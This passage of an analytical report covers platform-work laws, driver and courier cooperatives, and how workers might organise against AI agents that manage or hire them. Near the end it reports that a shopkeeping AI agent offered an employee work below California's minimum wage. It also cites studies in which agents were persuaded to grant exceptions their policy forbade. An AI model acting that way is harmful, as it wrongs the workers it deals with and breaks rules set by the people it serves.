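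Unions elsewhere are trying to shape laws that are still being prepared. Fourteen Greek delivery workers' unions sent the labour ministry's legislative committee a memorandum asking for stronger protection, according to *Delivery workers demand stronger protections* (Simits, 2026). Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, reports union warnings that other countries plan to weaken existing labour laws. Under the directive's terms, implementing it is not a valid reason for lowering existing protection, but a government could give a different reason.

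Governments that adopt EU directives late may be fined. Interia's *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary* (2026), an opinion piece, accuses Poland's government of ignoring the problem while the country risks fines. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for adopting a directive on whistleblowers late. That fine is small compared with the taxes and social contributions that EU countries fail to collect from platform work, which the Commission estimates at up to €4 billion a year.

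Workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law puts it into effect, though courts must interpret existing law in line with it where they can. A survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, found that they earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. The deadline for putting the directive into national law changed little for them. When France legislates, its presumption of employment need not cover the period before 2 December 2026 for contracts that were already running.

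### The global treaty

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), known as Convention 193, covers platform workers whatever their employment status. The International Labour Conference adopted it on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Bot Populi reports that the US and New Zealand governments voted against it and that 14 governments abstained, including those of Australia, Canada, India, Japan and the United Kingdom.

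Each country's government has two votes, and its employers and workers have one each. If these governments used both of their votes, they account for 4 of the 8 votes against and 28 of the 36 abstentions, so very few employers' delegates can have voted against or abstained. One likely reason for their support is that their side helped write the most sensitive parts. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, writes that the articles on responsible use of automated systems, review of decisions and deactivation came out of closed-door talks between the employers' and workers' spokespersons.

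The text on automated systems is weaker than the EU's. Platforms must tell workers and their representatives that they use such systems to monitor, evaluate or make decisions about work, and how far this affects working conditions or access to work. Platforms do not have to disclose the systems' parameters or their relative importance. Workers can request a written explanation of significant decisions that harm them, and a review "as appropriate" if they lose pay or their account. Governments must ensure "appropriate human involvement" in these explanations and reviews, and protect platforms' commercially sensitive information.

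De Stefano argues that a review must involve a person who can reverse the decision, because having software repeat the same calculation is not a review. This reading is sensible, but the treaty does not explicitly say so.

The treaty is stronger on organising. Countries must respect freedom of association and recognise the right to collective bargaining throughout the platform economy, including for self-employed workers. Another article requires "responsible use" of automated systems, consistent with those rights. De Stefano concludes that governments must promote bargaining over how the systems affect pay, shifts and discipline. He assisted the workers' side in the negotiations and had earlier drafted a convention for the international union federation that included detailed articles on consultation and bargaining over algorithms. The adopted treaty has no such articles, which suggests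 that unions could not win them. A national court may still accept his broader reading.

The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and it comes into force twelve months after the second ratification. A country that ratifies must put the treaty into effect through laws, collective agreements, court decisions or similar means, after consulting employers and unions. It can exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if they pose special problems, but must give its reasons.

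In November, Lemos and Carvalho (2026) reported in *Governo envia ao Congresso proposta de ratificação da Convenção 193 da OIT* that Brazil's government had sent the treaty to Congress, where it needs 60% of the votes in both houses. Mauritius is at an earlier stage. Union leaders there met the labour minister on 7 September to press for ratification, according to *Mauritius*, published by BWI, an international federation of construction unions.

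### Latin America's own laws

Several Latin American countries passed platform laws before the treaty existed, and critics say these laws leave out too many workers. Uruguay's 2025 law covers only goods delivery and urban passenger transport, according to PDELC's *ILO approved Convention on work based on digital platforms*, while the treaty applies to every sector. The Uruguayan law therefore does not cover a cleaner or translator who finds work through an app in Montevideo.

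Chile's 2022 law created separate rules for dependent and independent platform workers, with fewer protections for the independent ones. Platforms write the contracts and have an incentive to classify workers as independent because it is cheaper. A worker who disagrees with the classification has to go to court.

Mexico's reform leaves most app workers without the full benefits, but it requires platforms to explain to them in writing how algorithms affect their work. The duty is to inform individual workers, and UNTA, the app workers' union, still needs a collective agreement to change anything in the document.

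### Rules for ordinary workplaces

Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* contrasts Convention 193's protection of platform workers with the use of similar software throughout the economy. Neither the convention nor the Platform Work Directive protects an office worker whose shifts and appraisals come from an algorithm.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to ordinary employers. It classes many AI systems used in recruitment, task allocation, monitoring, promotion and dismissal as "high-risk". Before using one at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to it, but need not ask for their views. This duty was due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest. The Act has also banned the use of AI to infer emotions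 at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

German works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a company, have far more power. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts interpret "designed to" broadly, to include any technology that can be used that way. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board made up of equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides.

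A works council at a German warehouse could refuse to approve scanners that time each worker until the employer promised not to use the data for dismissals. Since 2021, German works councils have also not had to prove that they need an expert when they have to assess AI.

This power depends on whether the employer can monitor workers through the system. In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg ruled that a company did not need its works council's agreement to let staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there. The council can't veto a system merely because it will eliminate jobs, and self-employed couriers have no council. Employees have a council only if they elect one, and fewer than half of Germany's private-sector employees have one.

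The EU may extend consultation rights to other workplaces through a planned Quality Jobs Act. In December 2025 the Commission opened the first round of talks on the act with unions and employers, and planned to publish a proposal by the end of 2026. The talks covered algorithmic management, among other topics, and the European Parliament had asked for legislation on it that month. The Platform Work Directive took five years to go from proposal to the deadline for member states to put it into national law. At that pace, a proposal made at the end of 2026 would take effect in late 2031.

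The table places each law at the highest level of influence it gives representatives over automated systems.

| Law | Workers covered | Representatives' influence |
|---|---|---|
| ILO Convention 193 | Platform workers in countries that ratify | Informed |
| EU AI Act | Workers subject to high-risk AI | Informed |
| Platform Work Directive | Self-employed platform workers | Informed, on personal data |
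| Platform Work Directive | Employed platform workers | Consulted |
| German works council law | Employees with a works council | Must agree to monitoring technology |

The American ride-hailing laws, which oblige companies to negotiate, sit between consultation and agreement.

### Cost and speed

Consultation is much cheaper for platforms than giving workers employee status, although employers object that these duties are expensive. When the Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in 2021, it estimated that platforms could pay up to €4.5 billion more a year if workers won employee status. Most of that is the ordinary cost of employing people, such as social contributions and holiday pay, which platforms would owe even if they disclosed no parameters. If a platform with 2,000 workers paid €20,000 for an expert, that would cost €10 per worker.

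The stronger objection is that consultation takes time. Platforms adjust their software constantly, and a company that had to discuss every adjustment could not respond to a sudden shortage of drivers. The directive therefore requires consultation only on substantial changes and lets governments limit how often representatives can call in an expert. Delay is a more serious problem for German employers, because a dispute with a works council can hold up a new system for months. Many avoid repeated disputes by signing a general agreement on how the company may use data from any new software.

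Some evidence suggests that worker representation does not stop employers from adopting new technology. The economists Belloc, Burdin and Landini studied more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries and found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots. OECD surveys of finance and manufacturing published in 2023 found that workers whose employers consulted them about new technology were more likely to report that AI had improved their performance and working conditions. Neither finding proves that consultation helped, because well-run firms may be more likely both to consult their staff and to invest in good technology.

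Companies also worry that disclosure will help people manipulate their systems. They have a point, since #DeclineNow relied on a guess about how DoorDash raised its offers, and drivers who knew the actual parameters could coordinate more precisely. The risk of manipulation is a good reason to withhold some details of fraud detection from the public, but a weaker reason to hide how the software sets pay. Drivers who use pay information to decide which jobs to accept are doing what the platforms say self-employed people are free to do.

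## Do worker-owned platforms give workers control?

Even under the strongest of these laws, the company still designs the software. Members of a platform cooperative own the company, so in principle they can write the software's rules themselves.

Members usually buy a share and get one vote each, however many hours they work. They elect a board, which sets the platform's commission, appoints managers and decides what to do with any surplus. Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) described this arrangement at the Drivers Cooperative in New York, a ride-hailing company that took 15% of each fare when Uber and Lyft took roughly 20%. The cooperative planned to return any year-end surplus to its drivers.

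Suppose a cooperative handles $1 million in fares and takes 15%, or $150,000. If the office, insurance and app cost $120,000, it has $30,000 left to return to its members. Cooperatives usually divide a surplus according to the work each member did, so a driver who earned 1% of the fares would get $300.

Members control the software less directly, because the managers they indirectly appoint either hire engineers or rent a program from a supplier. A driver who wants to change how the app assigns trips has to persuade the board, and the cooperative has to be able to pay for the change.

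### How New York's drivers lost their app

The Drivers Cooperative opened to the public in New York City in May 2021. The Workers Lab, one of its funders, reported in its *Innovator Update* that the cooperative paid about 10% more than the legal minimum for Uber and Lyft drivers in the city and charged fares about 5% lower than those companies. The cooperative told Axios that its drivers earned about 30% more than they would elsewhere. Both sources have a stake in the cooperative.

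*The Blown Head Gasket Effect* (Tortorici, 2026) is a study of a drivers' cooperative based on three months of fieldwork in 2024 and 16 interviews. In 2022 the cooperative had recruited more than 9,000 drivers, completed 165,000 trips and took in $6.1 million. That is an average of about 18 trips a year per recruit, so most of them can hardly have used it. By the summer of 2024, fewer than 50 drivers worked for it full time, about 50 more drove occasionally, and revenue had fallen by about 60% from 2022.

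The cooperative spent $600,000 on its app in 2022, mostly from grants. That was about two-thirds of the $915,000 that a 15% commission on $6.1 million would have brought in. In an internal chat in December 2023, one driver calculated that engineering and maintenance cost nearly $50,000 a month, which was all the cooperative had left after paying drivers. The app also couldn't prove that a driver had finished a job, so the brokers who passed on some of the work could withhold payment.

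Engineers in New York cost $150 to $200 an hour, while drivers earned $20 to $40. The engineers wanted market pay, and the drivers did not want the app to use up their cooperative's capital. Most of the technical team resigned in 2022. The president, Erik Forman, left the board in October 2023 and kept developing the app with engineers through a new company. The cooperative stopped paying for the Google service the app relied on, and the app stopped working in New York. Meanwhile, drivers in Minneapolis began using the same technology to recruit, and a new cooperative in Colorado adopted it. The New York drivers owned their company but had no practical control over the code it had paid for. Tortorici reports that the drivers had reconnected with the app by September 2025.

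Drivers had some say over how New York City's driver-owned ride-share cooperative treated them. They elected a Driver Board that could approve new members, discipline drivers and adopt the operating manual, according to *The Rise and Fall of NYC's Driver-Owned Ride-Share* (Khafagy, 2024). A separate board reviewed deactivations.

However, the Driver Board could only advise the board of directors on spending. In May 2023, sixteen Driver Board members declared no confidence in Forman and accused him of financial mismanagement. The directors denied that the company was losing money, and Forman said any member could inspect the accounts. He stayed for another five months. That December, two officers declared a 90-day state of emergency and extended their own terms by three years, but members elected a new board in September 2024.

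The cooperative's most ambitious pay rule was a guarantee of $30 an hour, before vehicle costs. A driver who signed up for a shift, attempted every trip and arrived on time for the first one would receive a top-up if the trips paid less. For example, a driver who earned $100 in four hours would get another $20. But the dispatch program, which the cooperative rented from an outside supplier, recorded trips and not hours worked, so staff kept spreadsheets and drivers phoned in their hours. Steven Suway, a former data engineer, told Khafagy he had warned that the guarantee could not work at scale. Three drivers said they had not received $30 an hour.

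The cooperative says it later automated the process. It reported paying $225,117 in top-ups between February 2022 and November 2023, and $9 million for trips, so top-ups added about $2.50 to every $100 of trip pay. The total shows that some drivers benefited, but not that everyone who qualified was paid. The guarantee was generous to drivers, but in Khafagy's account it was Forman who insisted on it, over the engineers' objections.

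### What members decide elsewhere

The Colorado cooperative set out to avoid New York's mistakes. New York's bylaws had given staff two board seats, and several drivers there thought drivers should hold most of the power. In Colorado, every board member is a driver, according to the magazine High Country News. Drivers buy a $300 share and keep 80% of each fare. The cooperative charges a flat rate with no surge pricing, generally 5% to 10% less than Uber and Lyft.

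Its app also shows drivers exactly what the customer pays and what they will receive, as its organiser, Minsun Ji, told the Denver newspaper Westword when it went live in August 2024. British Uber drivers had to make data access requests to find that out. But most of the Colorado cooperative's drivers did not yet have a vote when Shareable's *Driving change* reported just over 620 members and 3,000 drivers "on the ownership track".

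The all-driver board has less influence over dispatch. Westword reported that after problems with its first app, the cooperative relaunched with software from TADA, a private ride-hailing company based in Singapore. A selected group of drivers tested the new version for some months before the relaunch. The board can drop TADA if drivers dislike how the app assigns trips, an option Uber drivers don't have, but it probably cannot make TADA rewrite the matching rules for one small customer.

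Drivers own Drivers Coop-Colorado, but its membership agreement describes them as independent contractors who have no right to workers' compensation if they are injured.

CoopCycle, a federation of bicycle-courier cooperatives founded in Europe in 2017, writes its own delivery software and shares it with members. The software's licence, set out in CoopCycle's *Un bien commun*, lets cooperatives use the code only if they employ their couriers. In 2023 the federation claimed eighty cooperatives in a dozen countries (Thépot, 2023).

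*Solidarity across borders* (Gualavisí and Vizuete-Sandoval, 2026) explains that each cooperative in the CoopCycle federation has one vote. CoopCycle's *Empowering Riders, Redefining Delivery* describes salaried developers who work on a plan that members draw up together. A courier who wants orders shared out more fairly can raise this in the local cooperative, which can then ask the federation to build the change. Of the cooperatives discussed here, CoopCycle gives workers the clearest route to changing the software. However, the description of the developers' work comes from the federation itself, and a list of features that couriers requested and received would be stronger evidence.

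### Why a lower take rate may not raise pay

A ride-hailing app needs enough drivers to keep passengers from waiting and enough passengers to keep drivers busy. Each group goes where it finds more of the other, so the largest platform tends to attract both. Ji told Westword before the Colorado launch that the cooperative needed "massive numbers of drivers and massive numbers of riders".

Large platforms attracted passengers and drivers by spending investors' money on discounts and bonuses. Large investors usually want control, and a cooperative that gave it to them would no longer belong to its drivers. The New York cooperative raised $1.6 million from crowdfunding and $300,000 from foundations, which paid for an app but could not have paid for years of cheap rides.

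Without enough passengers, drivers wait longer between trips, and a long wait can cancel out a lower take rate. If a fare is $F$, the take rate is $t$, a trip takes $T$ minutes and the driver waits $w$ minutes before it, hourly pay before car costs is:

$$h = \frac{60 \times F(1-t)}{T + w}$$

The table compares a large platform that keeps 30% of a $20 fare with a cooperative that keeps 20%. The 30% is close to Uber's median share in Britain.

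| | Large platform | Cooperative, same wait | Cooperative, longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's pay per trip | $14 | $16 | $16 |
| Length of trip | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Wait before each trip | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Trips per hour | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Pay per hour | $28 | $32 | $24 |

The cooperative's driver earns $2 more on every trip but earns less per hour than a driver on the large platform once the wait exceeds about 14 minutes. If the cooperative also charges passengers 7.5% less, that threshold drops to just under 12 minutes. Even with no commission, a driver who waited more than 23 minutes for each $20 trip would earn less per hour than on the large platform.

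Actual waits in Colorado are far longer than that. GEO's *Drivers Cooperative wants to treat drivers better, but faces one big challenge*, which excerpts a 2026 report by the local news site Denverite, gives about 2,000 rides a month and 90 to 100 drivers logged on at any time. Even if all the rides took place in the same 12 hours of the day, there would be five or six an hour, and each logged-on driver would get one about every 17 hours.

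Nobody could live on that, so the drivers must be earning money elsewhere while logged on, most likely through Uber and Lyft. They can easily keep several apps open, and the table's comparison is too unfavorable for those who do. But a driver who is carrying an Uber passenger can't pick up the cooperative's, so its passengers may wait longer, and some will go back to Uber. Members could vote to limit the number of drivers, which would give each driver more trips, but passengers would then find even fewer cars.

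Low volume also leaves little money for software. At an average fare of $25, those 2,000 rides would bring in $50,000 a month, of which the cooperative would keep $10,000. It would need 10,000 rides a month to pay for an app as expensive as New York's, before any other costs. Renting an app from TADA is understandable, though it gives drivers less control. The Drivers Cooperative - Colorado also asks the public for donations.

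Taking a smaller cut doesn't set a cooperative apart from its rivals for long. Throo (2026) announced in September that its commercial ride-hailing app, which charges drivers no commission, had expanded from New York to Denver. Drivers in both cities who only want a better share of the fare can now get it without helping to run a cooperative.

### A cooperative that sold data

Driver's Seat, founded in the United States in 2019, did not have to find passengers because it did not sell rides. Its members were ride-hailing and delivery drivers who recorded their work in its app. According to the DRK Foundation, which funds social enterprises, the cooperative planned to use the data to show drivers how to earn more, and to sell the data to local and state governments for planning and regulation.

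The plan struggled commercially. The Platform Co-op Directory describes Driver's Seat as in a phase of "reflection and introspection" after about five years, and lists finding funding among its challenges. Foundations, including The Rockefeller Foundation, had supported it.

Governments were probably weaker customers than the founders had hoped, because a city that can order Uber and Lyft to hand over records of every trip, as New York did, has little reason to buy a sample of those records from volunteers. Members could use the app to choose better hours, but owning it gave them no vote on how Uber or DoorDash priced their work.

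Platform cooperatives that do sell a service often fail too. Tortorici's global survey identified more than 60 that were inactive or defunct.

### Contracts, cheaper permits and shared code

A public contract supplies passengers without advertising or discounts. The New York cooperative survived by driving people with disabilities for Access-A-Ride, a service of the city's transit authority that provides more than 30,000 rides a day through private firms. This gave its drivers steady work that did not depend on how many people had downloaded the app.

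But the cooperative was a subcontractor. By 2024 it got its trips through one of the authority's contractors, was often paid late, and was again using an outside dispatch program. Members could elect its leaders and still have little influence over which trips it got or when they were paid.

Procurement rules could help small cooperatives by letting them bid directly, guaranteeing prompt payment and allowing them to use their own dispatch software. The argument against special treatment is that disabled passengers need reliable service, and an agency might reasonably hesitate to depend on a company whose app had recently stopped working. Splitting large contracts would limit that risk. The Colorado cooperative planned from the start to work for Remerg, a nonprofit that helps people leaving prison, and has since sought a contract with a transit agency, according to Hoodline's *Fed-Up Denver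 Drivers Launch Rebel Ride App To Take On Uber* (2026).

Colorado's drivers also persuaded the legislature to cut the cooperative's annual permit fee to $16,000. Ride-hailing companies had previously needed a permit costing $111,250 a year to enter the market, whatever their size. If the cooperative keeps $5 from a typical $25 fare, the $95,250 saving equals its commission on about 19,000 rides, or more than nine months of business.

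Shared code can spread the cost of software over many cooperatives. Gualavisí and Vizuete-Sandoval estimate that a delivery cooperative would otherwise have to spend thousands of dollars and months of work on its own system. CoopCycle uses its *Coopyleft* licence to keep commercial competitors from benefiting. Cooperatives and associations may use the code, but ordinary companies may not, and a company converting to a cooperative has four years to finish.

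Cooperatives that share CoopCycle's software still need money to adapt it to local conditions. In Argentina, a federation of technology cooperatives asked a government agency to fund that work. The government elected later was hostile to cooperatives and cut support for them. The software also doesn't find customers for a new cooperative, though this may matter less for couriers who sign up a few dozen local shops than for drivers who need thousands of passengers.

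### India's state-backed cooperative

Bharat Taxi has grown large faster than any other driver cooperative. Eight national cooperative institutions set it up in June 2025 with support from the Indian government, and the cooperation minister launched the service in February 2026. PIB's *Bharat Taxi* (2026), a factsheet from the government's press office, reports nearly 800,000 registered drivers and about 4.1 million registered customers as of 25 July.

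Registrations are a poor measure of how much work drivers get, however. There are only about five customers for each driver. If each customer took two rides a week, a driver would average ten, so most drivers must still rely on other apps or street hails.

Bharat Taxi takes no commission on ordinary trips, while rivals typically take 20% to 30%, according to Business Today (2026). It charges drivers a subscription instead, plus 7% on bookings at its airport booths. A subscription suits drivers who get many trips, but the fee is the same in a quiet month. Bharat Taxi keeps 20% of the cooperative's earnings as capital in the drivers' name and shares out the rest in proportion to the distance each has driven.

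The company says that its drivers' monthly incomes have risen by 25% to 30% and that passengers pay nearly 15% less, according to IANS's *Over 35 lakh users, six lakh drivers*. Both claims can be true, because removing a 25% commission leaves room for lower fares and higher pay. A trip that used to cost ₹100 and pay the driver ₹75 could cost ₹85 and pay the driver ₹85. Pay per trip would then rise by only 13%, so drivers would also need more trips to reach the company's figure, and the subscription fee would reduce their gain.

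Drivers have much less power over the Bharat Taxi cooperative than suggested by its slogan, which translates roughly as "the driver is the owner". They can gain ownership rights by buying shares worth ₹500, and some board seats are reserved for them, but only two drivers joined the 11-seat board when it first met in October 2025, according to Rural Voice's *Bharat Taxi Holds First Board Meeting, Jayen Mehta Elected as Chairman*. The new chairman ran Amul, India's giant dairy cooperative, and the vice chairman was the deputy head of a government development corporation. Seven directors had won seats for institutional members unopposed, the trade news site Indian Cooperative reported. Jha's *Bharat Taxi* (2026) describes two more institutional nominees winning unopposed in August 2026.

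Bharat Taxi denies that its driver directors are symbolic. In Indian Cooperative's *True Power* (2026), it says they assess key policies, including fares, incentives and operating rules, before the cooperative adopts them. This amounts to consultation, which the Platform Work Directive requires for employees. The driver directors vote, but the other directors can outvote them on any question.

A Delhi drivers' union has already accused the cooperative Bharat Taxi of unfair earnings, inadequate welfare benefits and financial irregularities, according to Indian Cooperative's *Drivers’ Union raises Bharat Taxi issues before Shah*. Protesters tried to take their complaints to the cooperation minister, Amit Shah, but the union alleged that police detained several of them first. The union may have gone to a minister because it was also protesting about other companies, but Shah was a sensible person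 to approach about Bharat Taxi too, given who runs it.

A government could fund a cooperative without controlling it by lending the starting capital and letting the founding institutions give up board seats as driver membership grows. Drivers would need six of Bharat Taxi's 11 seats to set fares or dispatch rules without the institutions' agreement.

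## Would these methods work when the manager is an AI agent?

Workers developed almost every method described so far against companies whose software manages large numbers of people. The nearest thing to a protest against an AI agent is the Stockholm baristas' "Hall of Shame", so any forecast about agents has to be inferred mostly from platforms. The forecast also depends on how the agent hires, because staff whose workplace has one AI manager are in a very different position from people who do single tasks for many agents.

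Platform campaigns went best where workers faced the same company under the same rules, could find one another, knew whom to hold responsible, and were hard to replace at short notice. The table's first column draws on the protests and court cases already described. The other two are largely inferred from Andon Labs' two workplaces and RentAHuman's listings.

| | Delivery platform | One AI manager over a workplace | Many agents hiring through a marketplace |
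|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpart | One company across a city | One employer | Hundreds of requesters |
| Rules | Shared, often secret | One agent, variable decisions | Different for each task |
| Contact | Restaurants, car parks, chat groups | Shared workplace | Very little |
| Legal responsibility | Known company, disputed status | Known employer | Unclear |
| Replacement | Easy where couriers are plentiful | Depends on local hiring | Easy, especially for online tasks |

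### Who would a strike hurt?

YeckehZaare audited 779 RentAHuman listings from 469 requester names, or about 1.7 listings per name. Listings with an agent or bot label averaged 3.6 per name, or 1.9 excluding the one name that posted half of them.

When Just Eat's couriers log off, the company bears the loss from every undelivered meal and can raise pay for everyone. If RentAHuman's workers stopped accepting tasks, hundreds of requesters would share the loss, and most would be missing only one or two photographs. Few would lose enough to negotiate, and a requester that gave in could raise pay only for its own next worker.

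A refusal campaign against a single requester would rarely be worth the effort. Suppose 20 people each spend an hour, worth $15, pressing one requester to pay $10 more per task. Their time is worth $300 in total, but if each listing hires one person, the average requester's concession is worth $17.

Some requesters will also be gone before anyone can organise. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a Hungarian artist, Peter Weiler, who paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them. It was the first time Weiler had used the site.

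The 1.7 figure comes from an incomplete snapshot of a single day, and nobody has verified the names. One company could post under ten names, and its workers wouldn't know they were all working for the same company. A rule requiring the marketplace to show the person or company behind each listing would help them find out.

Workers could instead organise against the marketplace, which sets the terms for all of them. Mechanical Turk has many requesters too, and its workers have used a tool called Turkopticon to review them so that other workers can avoid bad ones. Reviews would work less well against agents if their owners could easily return under a new name.

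At Andon Market, by contrast, all the staff answer to one agent and one company. The agent needs people to open the shop and hand over the goods, so a handful of employees could stop sales.

### Rules that vary, and an agent that listens

Workers can uncover a secret rule if the software applies it consistently. An agent built on a language model may judge similar cases differently, as Luna did when it logged six late arrivals and let 11 others pass. A worker who hears that a colleague got away with something can't tell whether the cause was favouritism, a better excuse or chance.

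Suppose an agent approves 80% of requests from day staff and 70% from night staff. If it applied a fixed rule, staff could show that it treated the shifts differently by finding two identical requests, one from each shift, that got different answers. If its answers to identical requests varied, staff would need to compare about 290 decisions from each group to have a good chance of detecting the gap with a standard statistical test.

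The same variability means that workers can try to persuade an agent, as Felix Johnson did when he got $24 an hour instead of $21. The closest experiments involve customers and salespeople, not workers. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) describes one in which a user persuaded a customer-service agent to grant an exception that its policy forbade. In another, an agent that screened sales leads accepted a sales representative's word in nearly every case where the company's records contradicted it.

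Newer models give in less often. The same paper cites a benchmark of 22 models in which an older one went along with false claims stated with authority on 80% of questions, while the advanced ones did so on at most 11%. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns legal decisions, cites earlier work that found something similar for larger models and those that reason at length before answering. These findings are about questions and claims, so they don't settle how an agent would treat a reasonable request for a day off. But they suggest workers shouldn't count on AI managers staying as easy to sway as the agents of 2025.

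An employer can also have a stricter agent supervise a lenient one. Anthropic did this in its office shop, adding an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash to push the shopkeeping agent to perform better. According to The Decoder, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, though the overall results were mixed.

An agent that grants favours to whoever asks may not help workers as a group. It could ease complaints one at a time, as the station supervisor did in Lei's study of Chinese couriers. A rigid agent makes exceptions harder to get. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), workers who received assignments from AI systems said that everyone assumed the output was correct and that they had fewer chances to negotiate exceptions. One of them said, "I miss the connections I had with managers or even other workers". Workers who talk less to colleagues will also take longer to learn that they share a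 complaint.

People hired through RentAHuman have even less contact with each other, since many tasks send one person to one place once. But the site, unlike Uber, lets visitors browse profiles by location and skill. An organiser could search for workers in a city and post a bounty paying them to attend a meeting. At Weiler's rate of $35 an hour, a one-hour meeting of 20 people would cost $700. This approach is untested, and the site could take the listing down.

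### Who is the employer?

JURIST's commentary names three possible legal parties behind an AI agent's hiring: the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the marketplace.

Under ordinary legal principles, a principal is liable for wrongs that a human agent commits with its authority. *How to Count AIs* (2026) extends this reasoning to people who use AI agents, and uses the term "thin identity" for a system that traces an AI agent's acts to a human. The paper argues that such tracing would solve only a small share of the problems AI agents will cause, because pressure on the principal won't always change what the agent does. But a worker who is owed $20 for a photograph would mainly need to find the principal.

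It may be hard to trace the person behind an agent. HCAMag points out that an anonymous developer could have built the agent, run it in another country and paid in cryptocurrency. Alexander Liteplo, RentAHuman's founder, told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings, so there is usually a person to find. But the site relies on its users to say whether they are humans or agents.

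In *AI is hiring*, Mixon (2026), the managing attorney of a California appeal court, imagines a gig worker who breaks an ankle on a warehouse errand for an AI agent, and asks who the employer would be. The question is more serious when someone is hurt because, in the United States, an employee would normally have workers' compensation, while an independent contractor would have to find somebody to sue.

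There is some agreement among lawyers that AI control could turn a contractor into an employee. A commentator in JURIST argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the stronger the case for employment. Bodman, an American law firm, warns companies that using AI to assign work and review performance could also support classifying a contractor as an employee. Paul DeCamp of Epstein Becker Green, a firm that represents employers, says a contractor who chooses an AI tool to organise their own work could remain independent, and he distinguishes this from a business using AI to plan the contractor's work.

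This argument would help a worker whom an agent directs every day, but probably not someone who photographs one shelf, because American courts also consider how long a working relationship lasts. Marketplaces also write their terms to avoid creating an employment relationship. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* describes workers as independent contractors, not employees of the requester or Amazon. Courts can disregard such a clause, but when a worker has many requesters, it is hard to say which one should count as the employer.

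### Does a marketplace for agents count as a platform?

If the new platform laws cover work managed by an AI agent, they would give workers some rights without first making them prove that they are employees. The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers only companies that organise paid work and use automated systems to manage it. Organising work means playing at least a significant role in matching workers with clients, so a site that only advertises offers is not a platform.

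RentAHuman tells clients on its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, that they can check a profile's verification, let an AI agent choose the worker, and release the payment from escrow once they approve the proof. These services go beyond advertising, so RentAHuman has a good chance of meeting the test on organising work.

The condition about automated systems is less clear, and a court could read it either way. The agent that picks the worker and judges the photograph belongs to the client, so RentAHuman could argue that its own site doesn't make these decisions. But the directive requires only that the service "involves the use of" such systems and doesn't specify who must run them.

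The presumption of employment would be hard to apply in any case. It depends on the platform directing the worker, but here the client's agent gives the orders. A worker might gain the directive's rights to information and human review and still have no employer. The directive covers work done in the EU, wherever the site is based, so the sign holder in Budapest could try to use it once Hungary has put it into law.

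The ILO's Convention 193 is broader, because it covers businesses that organise or merely "facilitate" work. De Stefano reads it as excluding job boards and digital noticeboards, but it should cover RentAHuman, which provides escrow and matching. An AI agent can't be a platform under the treaty, because a platform must be a legal or natural person. In countries that ratify it, workers would gain the right to leave, without undue consequences, a job that puts them in serious and imminent danger. That could matter a great deal to workers whose manager sees only the photographs they send.

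Neither law covers ordinary shop staff, but they hardly need such a law to establish who is responsible. According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's trial, the shopkeeping agent offered an employee security work at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. If the employee had taken the job, Anthropic would presumably have owed the difference.

When an employer buys its AI manager from a software company, workers may be able to sue the software company too. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes the case of Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening software and was rejected every time, often within minutes. In 2023 Mobley sued Workday, but not the employers, for discrimination. He argued that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of a party that acts for another. In 2024 the court let the claim proceed. The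 law firm Dorsey & Whitney explains that this reasoning applies where the employer relied on the software to make hiring decisions.

The Mobley case is unusual because the makers of personnel software have mostly escaped liability for harm to workers, according to an article by Elizabeth Tippett that Das Acevedo (2026) reviews in *AI at Work*. The case is about discrimination, so a win for Mobley would not oblige a software company to bargain with anyone.

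### How quickly could someone else do the work?

RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries, or about 1,000 for each of the 779 listings in the audit. This ratio overstates the competition, because signing up takes little effort and the audit missed some listings. But even if only one profile in 100 belonged to an active worker, there would be about ten active workers for each listing. In the example based on DoorDash, drivers no longer gained by joining a refusal campaign when there were 1.4 times as many drivers as the work required.

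Refusing work on RentAHuman also doesn't trigger the automatic price rises that helped #DeclineNow, because a bounty's price stays the same unless the requester changes it. An agent can leave the listing up at the same price, or repost it, with almost no effort.

Workers are harder to replace when a task is local and urgent. About half the audited listings required physical action, and a worker in Manila can't inspect a shopfront in Porto. That inspection can usually wait a few days, though, which gives the agent time to find someone else. RentAHuman's suggested uses include documenting an event, and an agent that loses its photographer an hour beforehand may not have time to find another. Refusing such urgent local jobs together would probably be the most effective form of strike on the site.

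Software may replace workers on online tasks. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulated a gig market with AI agents as the workers. Open bidding and flat fees made pay fall faster, and the agents' ability to do several jobs at once concentrated the work among a few winners. The paper describes its market as a stylised test, so it does not estimate how far real pay would fall.

### Agents that work for the workers

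Workers could use their own AI agents to read a hundred listings, flag the ones that require identity documents and work out the hourly pay after travel. YeckehZaare's audit shows why workers should test such a tool before relying on it. A program built from hand-written keyword rules caught only 10.4% of the listings that human coders said required proof of identity. A language model would probably do much better, but even one missed warning could lead a worker to give a passport photo to a stranger.

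Checking pay is a more promising use. A study of British Uber drivers required matching trips to payments across 40 or more files per person. An agent could do this for every union member, file the data requests and chase late replies. Where the EU directive applies, workers could have platforms send their data straight to the union's tool.

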